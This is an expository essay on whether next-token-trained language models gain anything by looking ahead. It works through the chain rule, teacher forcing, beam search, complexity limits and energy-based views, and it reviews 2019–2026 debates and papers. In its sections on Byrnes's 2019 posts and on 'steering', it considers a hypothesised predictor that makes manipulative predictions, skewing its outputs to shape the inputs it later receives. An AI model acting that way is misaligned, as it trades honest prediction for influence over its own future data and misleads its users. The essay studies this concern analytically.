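# Whether a next-token predictor has any reason to look ahead

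## What next-token training rewards, and what looking ahead means

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually begin its training by giving it the start of a text and having it assign a probability to every token that could come next. A system trained this way is a next-token predictor. It predicts one token at a time, but the people who wrote the training text often knew how a sentence would end when they began it. To predict their sentences well, the system might need some idea of the ending too. It might not need one if the probability of the next token already reflects everything that considering likely futures could add. Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2019, partly because "looking ahead" can mean several things.

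### One sentence, scored token by token

In the sentence "She ate an apple.", we can count each word and the full stop as one token. At each step, the model receives the tokens so far, called the history, and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token. This is the conditional probability of the next token given the history, or the conditional for short. Training then penalizes the model by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is one bit for a token given probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and one more bit for each further halving. The probabilities below are made-up round numbers.

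| History | Token that came | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | She | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| She | ate | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| She ate | an | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| She ate an | apple | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| She ate an apple | . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the total penalty falls over an enormous collection of such sentences.

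Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token given the context. Suppose the next token must be "a" or "an", and in text of this kind it is "a" three times in four. A model that gives "a" a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. The average loss would be 1 bit if the model gave "a" a probability of 0.5, and 0.94 bits if it gave "a" 0.9.

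Now add up the table. The five penalties come to 18 bits. Multiply the five probabilities instead and the result is 1/262,144, or 2 to the power of minus 18, which is the probability that the model gives to the sentence as a whole. The two numbers agree because of the chain rule of probability. In logarithms it reads

log P(x_1, …, x_n) = log P(x_1) + log P(x_2 | x_1) + … + log P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}),

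where x_t is the token at position t and the bar means "given". The right-hand side is the sum, over all positions t, of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The same 18-bit loss can be described in two ways. We can say the model did five small jobs, each scored separately. Looking ahead then seems pointless, because the model's work on "an" was over once "an" had been scored. But looking ahead seems natural if we say the model did one job, spreading probability over whole sentences, and treat the five steps as only a way to calculate the score. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that even the left-to-right order is only one of the possible ways to break up the joint probability; one could just as well start from "apple" and predict "an" from it.

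Blondel, Sander and colleagues make the whole-sentence description exact in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025). They start from the chain rule and set up a one-to-one correspondence between next-token predictors and energy-based models, which give a single score to an entire sequence. The correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, a formula from reinforcement learning that values a step by its immediate reward plus a smoothed value of everything that may follow. So we can write the conditional for "an" with a term for "an" itself and a term for all the ways the sentence might continue. However, the correspondence is between mathematical functions, and a trained network might compute the same conditional in a quite different way.

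The chain rule also shows that a system that writes one token at a time can, in principle, reproduce text that took planning, contrary to one objection to next-token predictors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that any distribution over texts has a set of next-token conditionals that reproduces it exactly, and a sufficiently expressive predictor can represent them. They note that this leaves open whether training will find those conditionals.

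### Fixed text in training, the model's own text in generation

The text is fixed during next-token training. If the model gives "a" a much higher probability than "an" after "She ate", but the text has "an", the model incurs a loss of four bits. It then predicts the next token from "She ate an". Conditioning on the true text instead of the model's own guesses is called teacher forcing. A guess therefore doesn't affect which tokens come next or how hard they are to predict.

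During generation, unlike in training, the model chooses a token and adds it to the history for the next prediction. It either samples the token from its probabilities or takes the most probable one; *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives formulas for both. If the model picks "a", the sentence has to continue from "She ate a", and "apple" becomes very unlikely.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that critics of next-token prediction confuse these two situations. Critics often say that small errors compound. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error passes 86 per cent by the 200th token. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this arithmetic, but it concerns generation. A model may have learned nearly perfect conditionals and still make mistakes while generating text, and an outside program that checks its work and backtracks could then correct them. Such a program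 would not help if teacher forcing had produced bad conditionals in the first place.

After next-token training, developers train most deployed systems further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs and receives a reward for them. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variety that uses checkable answers, where the model trains on texts it has generated itself and the only signal is a single number. A reward for the whole output gives early tokens credit for what they lead to, so the model has a clear reason to look ahead at this stage. The dispute is about the earlier stage, when the model learns only to predict the next token. Evidence from a finished chatbot needs careful interpretation here, because any lookahead it shows may have come from the later training.

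### What the loss rewards and what the network computes

Log loss scores a network's predictions without specifying how the network should make them. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this by comparison with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction without making them think about reproduction whenever they do a sum. This analogy can't show what a particular network does, so the essay's other example is better evidence. A team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude predicts where a line break will fall. This is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The team found a method that would be hard to guess from the task. The network represents the quantities involved, such as the number of characters so far on the line, along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them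 by rotating the curves.

The questions "does the training reward looking ahead?" and "does the trained network look ahead?" may therefore have different answers. An objective is short-sighted if it gives no credit for predictions about tokens beyond the one being predicted, and it is a lookahead objective if it rewards such predictions directly. Next-token log loss is short-sighted because the loss on "an" depends only on the probability the model gave "an", not on anything it may have computed about "apple". But a network might work out something about "apple" because that helps it predict "an". It might also do work at one position that improves predictions only at a later one, since computation at later positions can use the results from earlier ones.

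### Anticipation, search and steering

Looking ahead here means any computation inside the network about tokens later than the next one. This excludes search by an outside program. A developer can wrap a model in a program that tries out several continuations and keeps the best, but this is not evidence of what the network computes before it emits a token.

The mildest form of looking ahead is anticipation, which means representing something likely to come later without comparing alternatives. Suppose the text so far is "There was one apple left in the bowl. She ate". A network that already represents "apple" as the likely noun can use that to raise the probability of "an", without comparing "apple" with any other noun.

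Search means generating several possible continuations, comparing them and using the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle, the path-star task, that can be solved with or without search. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped graph, along with the centre and an end point, and has to name the path from the centre to the end point. Suppose the arms are 1–4–7, 1–5–8 and 1–6–9, and the end point is 8. The answer is 1, 5, 8, and the hard token is the 5, because three links leave the centre. A network could find it by search, following all three arms outward and checking which one ends in 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it is easier to start at 8 and walk back, since only one path leads from there to the centre. A network that did this would compute a later token before an earlier one without comparing alternatives, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the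 network searched.

Steering, by contrast, means choosing an output for its effect on later text, even though this makes the current prediction less accurate. In the earlier example, "a" is right three times in four. Suppose sentences with "an" are easier to continue, because fewer nouns begin with a vowel, and a predictor therefore raises its probability for "an" from a quarter to a half. Its average loss on that word rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Under teacher forcing, this doesn't make the later text easier to predict, because the model is given the true text whatever it predicts. The network in the apple example also let a later word influence an earlier one, but it was not steering, because "an" was the better prediction.

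Someone who denies that language models search may be perfectly happy to grant that they anticipate, and evidence of either leaves steering open. Researchers who look inside networks add to the confusion by drawing the line around "planning" in different places:

- *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) asks how much of the computation before the first output token carries information about later tokens, which is a matter of degree.
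- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) wants an internal feature that points to a particular later token, and it wants a causal effect: when experimenters subtract the feature and let the model write on, the later token has to be affected.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) asks for more. The representation of the later token must cause that token to appear and must also cause the words that prepare for it.

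*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires more than the ability to decode a model's future output, because that ability is little evidence of planning. Anyone can decode the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet the model has no need to plan. In a sentence that runs from "Texas" through "is" to "Austin", a network may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. Under the stricter definition, this is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce the "is". Even so, a network could meet both causal definitions without comparing possible continuations, so a paper that reports planning may have found anticipation without search.

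### Where the question arose

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, raised the matter in August 2019 in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post that he labelled as brainstorming. Earlier that month, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he had considered whether artificial general intelligence might come out of self-supervised learning, in which a system sees data with a part masked off and learns to predict that part from the rest. Next-token prediction is the case where the masked part is always what comes next. He hoped that such a system could serve as a safe and unambitious answerer of questions. (By 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he had come to think that general intelligence probably needs reinforcement learning as well, with a purely predictive model of the world as one component.)

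In the second post of 2019, Byrnes argued that a system rewarded only for predicting the next word may still be looking much further ahead. His example was the choice between "a" and "an" after "I bought", which depends on the word that follows. The system could look ahead explicitly, as in a beam search, which extends several candidate continuations side by side and keeps the most probable. It could also do so implicitly, since saying that Ahmed has just started singing a song describes the present but also predicts something about the next few minutes. Byrnes feared that such a system might begin to make manipulative predictions if its outputs affected its later inputs.

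One commenter proposed to deal with this by scoring the system on how accurately it predicts masked parts of the data it already has, with no term for the accuracy of hypothesised future predictions, as in beam search. Developers would train on a batch of data with this "short-sighted" objective, use the resulting knowledge to make whatever predictions they wanted, and repeat. The commenter asked what would be dangerous about such a system, even if it knew how people were using it.

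Byrnes replied that he had been assuming an objective of that sort all along. For example, someone watching television needs to realise that a commercial break is starting to predict the next frame, and that realisation is also a forecast of the next few minutes. In his view, the short-sighted objective doesn't reward the forecast directly, but still encourages it because it helps predict the next frame.

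Another commenter on the post argued the opposite, that if a system learns only the conditional distribution of the next token given the history, "there is no information to gain by looking ahead". The commenter allowed for exceptions, including systems that search for good explanations of their history and systems that learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, but applied the claim to plain next-token predictors without qualification.

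## The argument that looking ahead adds no information

A predictor that has read "She ate" could estimate the probability of "an" by generating many continuations and counting how many begin with "an". A commenter argued in 2019 that there is "no information to gain" from this for a system that learns only the probability of the next token given the preceding text. The continuations come from the system's own probabilities, so counting them can only reproduce the probability it started with.

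### Imagined futures and real ones

Write h for the history, x for the next token and f for everything after it. A language model imagines a future by drawing x with probability P(x | h) and then f with probability P(f | h, x). To get the share of imagined futures that begin with "an", we multiply these two probabilities and add up the results over every possible f:

Σ_f P(an | h) P(f | h, an) = P(an | h) Σ_f P(f | h, an) = P(an | h).

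The last step works because the probabilities of everything that could follow "an" add up to 1. If the model gives "an" a probability of 0.34, 34 per cent of the sentences it generates to look ahead will begin with "an", apart from sampling noise.

Thinking about the noun instead doesn't help. Suppose the sentence will be about an apple or a pear, perhaps with an adjective in front, as in "a red apple" or "an enormous pear".

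| Noun | Probability of the noun | Probability of "an" with that noun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| pear | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.34. By the law of total probability, the probability of "an" is the average of its probabilities under each possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. Learning that the noun was "apple" would raise the probability of "an" to 0.7, and learning that it was "pear" would lower it to 0.1, but the expected change before we learn the noun is zero.

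This last fact is called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should be more confident already. In September 2020, a commenter used this principle to restate the argument under an essay about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. The essay proposed that GPT-3 could predict better by learning to search internally through possible continuations. The commenter objected that GPT-3 only predicts the next step and never trains on its own outputs, so it should just match the conditional. One can regard the conditional as already reflecting all the possible future sequences, but a system that knows the conditional can't gain more by searching through them.

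The real noun carries information about the article that an imagined noun does not. In the example, a predictor that gives "an" 0.34 has an average log loss of 0.92 bits. If someone told it the real noun each time, it could give "an" either 0.7 or 0.1, depending on the noun, and lower its average loss to 0.63 bits. If it instead imagines a noun and treats it as the real one, it will often imagine "apple" when the text has "pear", or the reverse, and its average loss rises to 1.27 bits. It does better to average over its imagined nouns, but that returns it to a probability of 0.34 and a loss of 0.92 bits.

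A more general version of the argument covers every way of using imagined futures, not just averaging. Any lookahead inside the network has only the history to work from (plus random numbers, if the network uses them). No prediction made from these can have a lower log loss, on average, than the true probabilities of the next token given the history. A predictor that already has those probabilities therefore can't improve on them by looking ahead.

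### When the likeliest text begins with the less likely token

A good predictor should not give a token extra probability for leading to a likely text. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. There are ten equally likely continuations after A, while one particular continuation follows B nine times in ten. The most likely text then starts with B, with probability 0.36 against 0.06 for each text that starts with A, but the predictor should still give A a probability of 0.6.

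| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then any particular one of its ten continuations | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| B, then its usual continuation | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| B, then anything else | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The most likely complete text begins with B and is six times as likely as any text that begins with A. But ten texts begin with A, and together they make up 60 per cent of cases.

A predictor that correctly gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 has an expected log loss of 0.971 bits. If it looks ahead and swaps the two probabilities because the text continues smoothly after B, its expected loss rises to 1.088 bits, since the smooth continuation doesn't make B any likelier to come next. A smaller adjustment also raises the loss. Giving each token 0.5, for example, raises it to exactly 1 bit.

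An example in Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* has this problem. A system has to fill in the name of a promising solar cell material, and its developers will then feed it journal articles about whatever material it names. Papers on pyrite tend to be nonsense, while papers on hematite are clear and sensible. Byrnes thought the system might give "pyrite" a lower probability because implausible text would follow it. A commenter, interstice, replied that one can sample from the system's distribution instead of taking the most likely sequence. The system then outputs "pyrite" with the probability it assigns to that word alone, regardless of what follows. Any one article about pyrite may be very improbable, but some article about pyrite is certain to follow if the answer is "pyrite".

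Byrnes accepted that marking down "pyrite" would be illogical, but he thought it could happen in a system that picks a handful of specific scenarios and judges how plausible each one is. In the comments he gave a version with 500 slightly different continuations after one answer and a single definite continuation after the other. A system that compares individual scenarios would unfairly favor the second answer. In the A and B example, it would compare 0.06 with 0.36, when the relevant comparison is 0.6 with 0.4. So a predictor that searches can do worse than one that doesn't if it misuses the results.

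### What beam search is good for

Search does help with a different task, finding the most probable complete text. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, picks A in the example and ends with a text of probability 0.06. Beam search that keeps two partial texts at each step extends both A and B and finds the text with probability 0.36.

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, work out which methods of generation suit which goals. They assume that the predictor has converged to the true conditional probabilities, so any remaining difficulty lies in how to use them. To produce texts with the same frequencies as the real distribution, it is enough to sample one token at a time, without lookahead. In the example, sampling produces A in 60 per cent of texts and then each of its continuations equally often, which matches the real distribution.

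If the goal is to get one whole sequence exactly right, sampling is a poor method and lookahead can help, but lookahead can take a great deal of computation. Trauger and Tewari prove that no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the text can be optimal for every distribution. In their worst case, the number of queries to the predictor grows exponentially, reaching about 10 to the power of 20 for texts of 20 tokens with ten possible tokens. Shorter lookahead takes less computation but can miss the best output. They simulated simple random processes with eight states and scored each output by how many of its tokens were wrong. Even for short sequences with strongly peaked probabilities, decoders with limited lookahead failed to find the best output about 10 per cent of the time.

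No single method can both make the best guess at the whole text and best model the distribution of texts. A decoder that always writes B and its usual continuation makes the best possible guess, but it gives zero probability to the other 64 per cent of texts, so its log loss as a model of the distribution is infinite. This is an extreme version of what happened to the predictor that swapped its probabilities.

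The difference also helps explain why beam search has a bad reputation for stories and other open-ended writing. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails. Similarly, a text made up entirely of likely tokens is not typical, because human writers use a surprising word every so often. A search for the most likely text avoids those words.

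Repetition makes matters worse. After ten a's, another "a" is quite likely under the model, so a text that has begun to repeat itself can continue without becoming much less probable. In the comments on *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, interstice pointed to an example with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, in which searching for the most likely text gave degenerate results and plain sampling had less of this problem. Beam search has worked better in translation, where the output is short and there is something close to a right answer.

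The essay on GPT-3 noted that OpenAI didn't seem to offer beam search, and suggested that the model might already be looking ahead internally, so beam search would add nothing. A simpler explanation is that beam search produces poor text. In either case, how well beam search generates text is little evidence of whether a network should search when it predicts, because beam search looks for the most likely whole text, which networks aren't trained to find.

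### Forecasts of text and forecasts of weather

Another commenter on the essay gave a practical reason to doubt that internal search would pay. Predicting text is like predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecast gets worse quickly with distance. A predictor that looks frighteningly good over a short range will do little better than chance if we chain its predictions to a few times that range. To see how fast this can happen, suppose a predictor's best guess is right 60 per cent of the time at each token. Its chance of getting the next five tokens all right is about 8 per cent, and for the next ten it is 0.6 per cent. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not in real text.)

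The commenter gave two reasons why text should behave like this. People write to tell readers something, so they would not bother to write the last part of a text if they thought readers could work it out from the first. The model also has only the text, with no independent evidence of who wrote it or for whom. A byline is part of that text and could be false. A predictor that could guess what any given person would say next would still have to work out which person was writing.

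The essay's main example was a poem in which the obvious next word is "orange". The essay's argument was that a predictor that looks ahead would favour "marigold", because "orange" is hard to rhyme. The commenter replied that "orange" might be a good guess, for instance if the author was writing the poem to show that greedy prediction leads to dead ends. In the essay, the next token was an ellipsis, which a search for good ways to finish the poem would not have found.

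On this view, a network would gain little from search, and running something like beam search internally would take many parameters that it could use for other things. The essay's author replied that lookahead doesn't have to be accurate far ahead, since it only has to improve the next-word probabilities. The author also argued that a network that learned to look a short way ahead might then easily learn to look further, which would help it predict some texts, such as chess problems with their solutions. The author thought this step might be easy for a recurrent network, which runs the same computation repeatedly, but not for GPT-3, a transformer that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. The commenter agreed about transformers.

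The weather analogy seems stronger against search through exact wordings than against anticipation, because some features of a text can be predicted much further ahead than its exact words. Similarly, people in northern Europe can't forecast whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now, but they can forecast that January will be colder than July. A predictor may be unable to predict which words will end a poem and still predict with fair confidence that they will rhyme. Another commenter in the same discussion took roughly this position, and suggested that GPT-3 looked ahead through concepts that span many tokens, such as the idea that a sentence is meant to convey, and not through beam search. The analogy also leaves open how much a few tokens of search would help, and therefore whether the gain would justify the extra computation.

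### Fixed data and a known conditional

The no-information argument is a proof with two premises. One is that the data are fixed, as they are under teacher forcing, so the proof doesn't cover systems whose outputs affect the data they must later predict. The data would still be fixed if developers scored a model on several tokens at once. In *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant worried that such scoring would reward a model for outputting a token that makes the following ones easier to predict. Another answered that the true text would stay the same. After "Once upon a time, there was a", a model that predicted a long run of a's would be wrong, however easily each "a" follows from the one before.

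The other premise is that the predictor already has the conditional distribution of the next token. Trauger and Tewari explicitly assume a version of this, and justify it by considering the limit in which the training data and the model are large enough and training has minimized the loss. The assumption is standard in theories of text generation, but it leaves out the disputed question of how a network with limited size and training should arrive at its probabilities.

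In reply to the commenter who had drawn the weather analogy, the essay's author wrote that a perfectly optimal next-step predictor "would not be improved by lookahead or anything else", but that real predictors are imperfect both during and after training. The author was asking what training would encourage in a predictor that can still improve.

Suppose that, at one point in the poem, a predictor gives "orange" a probability of 0.7 and "marigold" 0.3. It then runs a beam search for the four most likely completions, and three of them begin with "marigold" because that word is easier to rhyme. The essay proposes mixing this result with the original probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, the probability of "marigold" becomes the average of 0.75 and 0.3, which is 0.525.

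Whether this helps depends on how accurate the original probabilities were. If poets write "marigold" eight times in ten here, the predictor's average loss falls from 1.49 to 0.96 bits. If they write it three times in ten, the original probabilities were exactly right, and the same adjustment raises the loss from 0.88 to 1.03 bits. The no-information argument describes the second case. In the first case, the predictor contained information about rhyme that affected its predictions of later words but not its choice between "orange" and "marigold", and the search applied that information to the earlier choice.

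An imperfect predictor doesn't necessarily gain from looking ahead. If the predictor had sampled imagined poems from its own probabilities and counted them, 70 per cent would have begun with "orange", and it would have learned nothing. The calculation at the start of this section works for any set of probabilities, accurate or not. To gain from looking ahead, an imperfect predictor has to do something other than count its imagined futures, and that has to correct more errors than it introduces. A preference for likely completions can easily make predictions worse, as the A and B example shows.

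The essay acknowledged that it was unclear how often a case like the poem comes up, and that it might be easier for a network just to learn which words are easy to rhyme. It also suggested building the mixture of prediction and beam search around GPT-2 from the outside, to test whether the mixture gives real text a higher probability than GPT-2 does alone.

The commenter with the weather analogy was not persuaded. Saying that a network accounts for likely futures by running a search means imagining an otherwise good predictor that doesn't account for them until the search is added. The commenter saw no reason for training to divide the work that way when it could adjust the probability of "orange" directly. This objection to one particular design has some merit, but it doesn't explain how the network gets the right probability for "orange" in poems it has never seen. The 2019 commenter had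 noticed a related difficulty. A predictor that reasons its way to an answer may end up with conflicting probabilities and no clear way to determine which to change. Even the commenter who appealed to conservation of expected evidence granted that a transformer might sometimes need something like an approximate beam search to estimate the conditional efficiently in a single pass.

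## The reply that looking ahead can be a way to compute the next token

Estimating the next token's probability takes computation, even when the history contains everything relevant. Suppose a predictor has read "4567 + 5432 =" and each digit is a token. The sum is 9999, so the next token is 9. With 5433 in place of 5432, the sum would be 10000 and the next token would be 1. The history determines the answer in both cases, but the predictor still has to do the addition. The first digit depends on whether there is a carry, which can start at the last digit. Someone using the usual school method adds from right to left, and so computes the last three digits of "9999" before the first, which is the next token.

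The no-information argument assumes that the predictor already has the true probabilities for the next token given the history. A real network has to compute its probabilities from the history with limited parameters and steps, and some of those steps may concern later tokens. On this reply, looking ahead can help the network compute the next token's probabilities even though it adds no new information.

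### A sum that a network can store

Suppose that after "I bought" the next noun is "orange" with probability 0.5, "apple" with probability 0.2 or "banana" with probability 0.3, and that nothing comes between the article and the noun. Then

P(an) = P(orange) + P(apple) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

A network could get the 0.7 for "an" by giving each noun a probability and adding up the probabilities of those that start with a vowel. If it left out "apple" and gave "an" only 0.5, its average log loss on the article would be 1 bit instead of 0.88. So training penalizes mistakes about the nouns here, even though the loss on the article is calculated only from the probability given to the article.

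However, training penalizes a wrong probability regardless of how the network arrived at it. Another network might have seen "I bought" many times, with "an" following seven times out of ten, and stored 0.7 without representing any noun. Both networks have the same loss on this sentence, so an incentive to get the sum right is not an incentive to search, or even to anticipate.

The two networks can perform differently on new histories. If the text reads "The shop had no oranges left. I bought", only apples and bananas remain, with probabilities in the ratio 2 to 3, so the probability of "an" falls to 0.4. A network that still gives "an" 0.7 has an average loss of 1.25 bits, against 0.97 for one that gives it 0.4. The network that stores answers needs a new entry for this history and another for a shop without apples. With 20 kinds of fruit, there are over a million possible combinations in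 stock. A network that represents the fruits can manage with 20 probabilities and a rule for excluding fruits that are out of stock. A network could also compromise by lowering the probability of "an" by a fixed amount whenever oranges are unavailable, which would often be roughly right.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023) describes a similar choice for text whose author is pursuing a goal. The author may plan ahead before choosing a word, or may rely on habits that already contain the results of planning. Chess players plan ahead in slow games but have to rely on habit in speed chess. A model that predicts such an author has the same options. Planning takes time at every prediction, while storing the results requires parameters and training data. Du and colleagues accept that a large enough network might store the results well enough in the average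 case. They worry that it would need a very large dataset, because ordinary training doesn't favour parameters that make sense as the pursuit of a goal.

An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much data this can take. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, generated random 30-bit strings and kept only those containing a particular pattern, so the right probability for a bit depends on where the pattern could still fit. They trained an ordinary next-token model on these strings, adjusted its probabilities using features of whole strings, including whether the pattern was present, and trained a second next-token model to match the result.

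| Training strings | Log loss of the second model, relative to the ordinary model | How much more often the second model produced the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 282 times |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 35 times |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 2.2 times |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.03 times |

Neither model ran a search when it predicted a bit. Information about whole strings greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but by 20,000 strings the ordinary model had learned to take the rest of the string into account without that information. This case favoured ordinary training because a small finite-state machine can calculate the exact probabilities for such strings.

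### Texts that are easy to check and hard to predict

For some texts, no small machine can do this. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to its variables that makes the formula true. One of their examples is

(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4), followed by 1101.

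This is easy to check, because A1 is true and appears in both brackets, so the whole formula is true. If we have only the formula and want the probability that the next digit is 1, we have to count the assignments that make the formula true, which are all equally likely. Of the 16 possible assignments, all eight with A1 true satisfy the formula, and so do three with A1 false, so the probability is 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 assignments.

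Lin and colleagues show that a general shortcut for the counting is very unlikely to exist. Their proof turns any formula into a related one whose possible first digits depend on whether the original has a solution. One way to do this is to add a new variable, B, at the front. The new formula is true if B and all the other variables are false, or if B is true and the original formula holds. It always has at least one solution, so a text of this kind always exists, but the first digit can be 1 only if the original formula has a solution too. A predictor that could tell whether a first digit of 1 has a probability above zero could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given formula has any solution. This is the classic example of an NP-complete problem, where a solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

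The theorem assumes that no program with a running time polynomial in the length of its input can solve NP-complete problems, even with a polynomial amount of precomputed data. Most complexity theorists accept this assumption. In a language model, the parameters serve as the precomputed data. So if a predictor's running time and number of parameters grow only polynomially with the length of the text, it can't have the right conditionals for all of these texts, however much data and computation go into its training. It can't even get every non-zero conditional right to within a constant factor. And if it gives every possible text a non-zero probability, it will sometimes rank an impossible text at least as high as a possible one of similar length.

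A predictor with exponentially many parameters could avoid the problem by storing the answer for every formula up to a given length and looking it up in a number of steps proportional to the length of the text. A predictor could instead spend much more time on each token, and Lin and colleagues mention explicit lookahead as one way to use that time. It could also write intermediate symbols before the tokens that count, though adding them at the end of the text would give it no extra power.

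So even if the conditional distribution already reflects every possible future, that may not help a network of realistic size. But the theorem is not evidence that networks search. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so for a long enough formula it can neither search through all the assignments nor store all the answers. On the hardest formulas it will predict badly. A little lookahead might help with easier ones, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

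The result also concerns the worst case. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked languages are like this, and Du and colleagues call the hard distributions artificial. Lin and colleagues still argue that the problem matters for real language, because people compose sentences to be logically coherent or to express a particular meaning. In one experiment, they multiplied an ordinary model's probability for a text by a learned score for the whole text. This improved prediction slightly but reliably on all three collections they tried (WikiText, Yelp reviews and news). In pilot experiments, models that used only a whole-text score did worse than ordinary next-token models, though this may have been because of how they were trained.

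### The term for everything that could follow

Blondel and colleagues set up a correspondence between next-token predictors and whole-text scores that shows how possible continuations enter a next-token score. Suppose a program gives each text a score, and the probability of a text is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose also that this score is a sum of local scores, one for each token given the tokens before it. Let r(h, x) be the local score of token x after history h, and let R(f | h, x) be the sum of the local scores in a continuation f.

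To find how probable x is as the next token, we add up the exponentials for all the texts that begin with h and then x. These texts share the local score of x, so we can take it outside the sum:

exp(r(h, x)) × Σ_f exp(R(f | h, x)).

The logarithm of this is the next-token score,

q(h, x) = r(h, x) + log Σ_f exp(R(f | h, x)).

We get the probabilities by taking the exponential of q for each candidate token and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The second term in q covers every continuation that could follow x, so an exact next-token score depends on those continuations as well as on the token itself.

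In the fruit example, suppose the exponentials of the scores are 5 for "an orange", 2 for "an apple" and 3 for "a banana", and the articles have local scores of zero. The continuation term is log 7 for "an" and log 3 for "a", so the probability of "an" is 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7, as before. If "an" had a local score of log ½ instead, the exponential of its total score would fall to 3.5, against 3 for "a", and its probability would be 0.54.

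Calculating the continuation term directly is infeasible for real text. The calculation can work backwards from the ends of all possible texts, but the number of texts grows exponentially with length. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 47 texts of ten tokens. The opposite conversion, from next-token scores to local scores, takes little compute because it only requires subtracting the continuation terms, which a computer can do for every position at once.

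Next-token training doesn't require the computationally demanding sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that if a model can represent any function, minimizing the ordinary log loss with teacher forcing leads to the same distribution over texts as training the whole-text scorer. They checked this with models small enough to calculate the sum exactly, and both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss. They also show that small errors in the scores have a limited effect. If no next-token score is off by more than 0.01, the distributions over texts of up to 100 tokens differ by at most 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

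Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token predictor can inherently look ahead, provided that it learns the right scores. This is true of the optimal function, whose probabilities take every possible continuation into account even though the objective scores only the next token. But a table with the entry "after 'I bought', give 'an' probability 0.7" satisfies the equation for q just as well as a network that considers which nouns might follow.

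We can even make the continuation term disappear without changing any probability. Let the local score of "an" be log 0.7, and let the scores of "orange" and "apple" after "an" be log 5/7 and log 2/7. The continuation term for "an" is then log(5/7 + 2/7) = log 1 = 0. The futures still matter, but their effect is now included in the local score. The size of the continuation term therefore depends on how we write the scores, so we shouldn't expect every good predictor to have a matching component. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual case, in which the network models the sum directly instead of calculating it exactly.

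Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard, since the network has to learn both the local score and a possibly complicated summary of all futures while using only earlier tokens. Their equivalence result also assumes that training reaches the minimum. For the logical formulas, the local scores need only a quick check of the finished text, but the continuation terms are infeasible to compute.

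### Letting a predictor read imagined futures

Du and colleagues tested whether explicit lookahead helps with prediction. They first trained an ordinary transformer, which then generated five continuations of five tokens each at every position. One or two further layers processed the history together with these continuations and predicted the next token. The added layers could learn any use of the continuations that lowered the loss, whereas counting how many continuations began with each token would only have reproduced the first model's probabilities.

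For one of the three tasks, Du and colleagues generated 50 random logical formulas, each with 15 variables and 64 clauses, a ratio at which such formulas tend to be hard to solve. For each formula, they gave higher probability to 15-bit strings that violated fewer clauses, and trained separate models to predict the last ten bits from the first five. The test strings began with five-bit combinations that the models had not seen in training.

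| Model | Log loss per token | Most likely token correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 layers | 0.489 | 87.5% |
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 0.486 | 87.8% |
| Ordinary, 5 layers | 0.476 | 88.6% |
| 3 layers plus 1 lookahead layer | 0.476 | 88.9% |

A single lookahead layer helped about as much as two ordinary layers. Du and colleagues found much the same in the other two tasks. One was restoring missing letters, such as turning "d-s--e-a-c-" into "discrepancy". The other was inflecting words in 52 languages, such as turning "spark" into "sparking".

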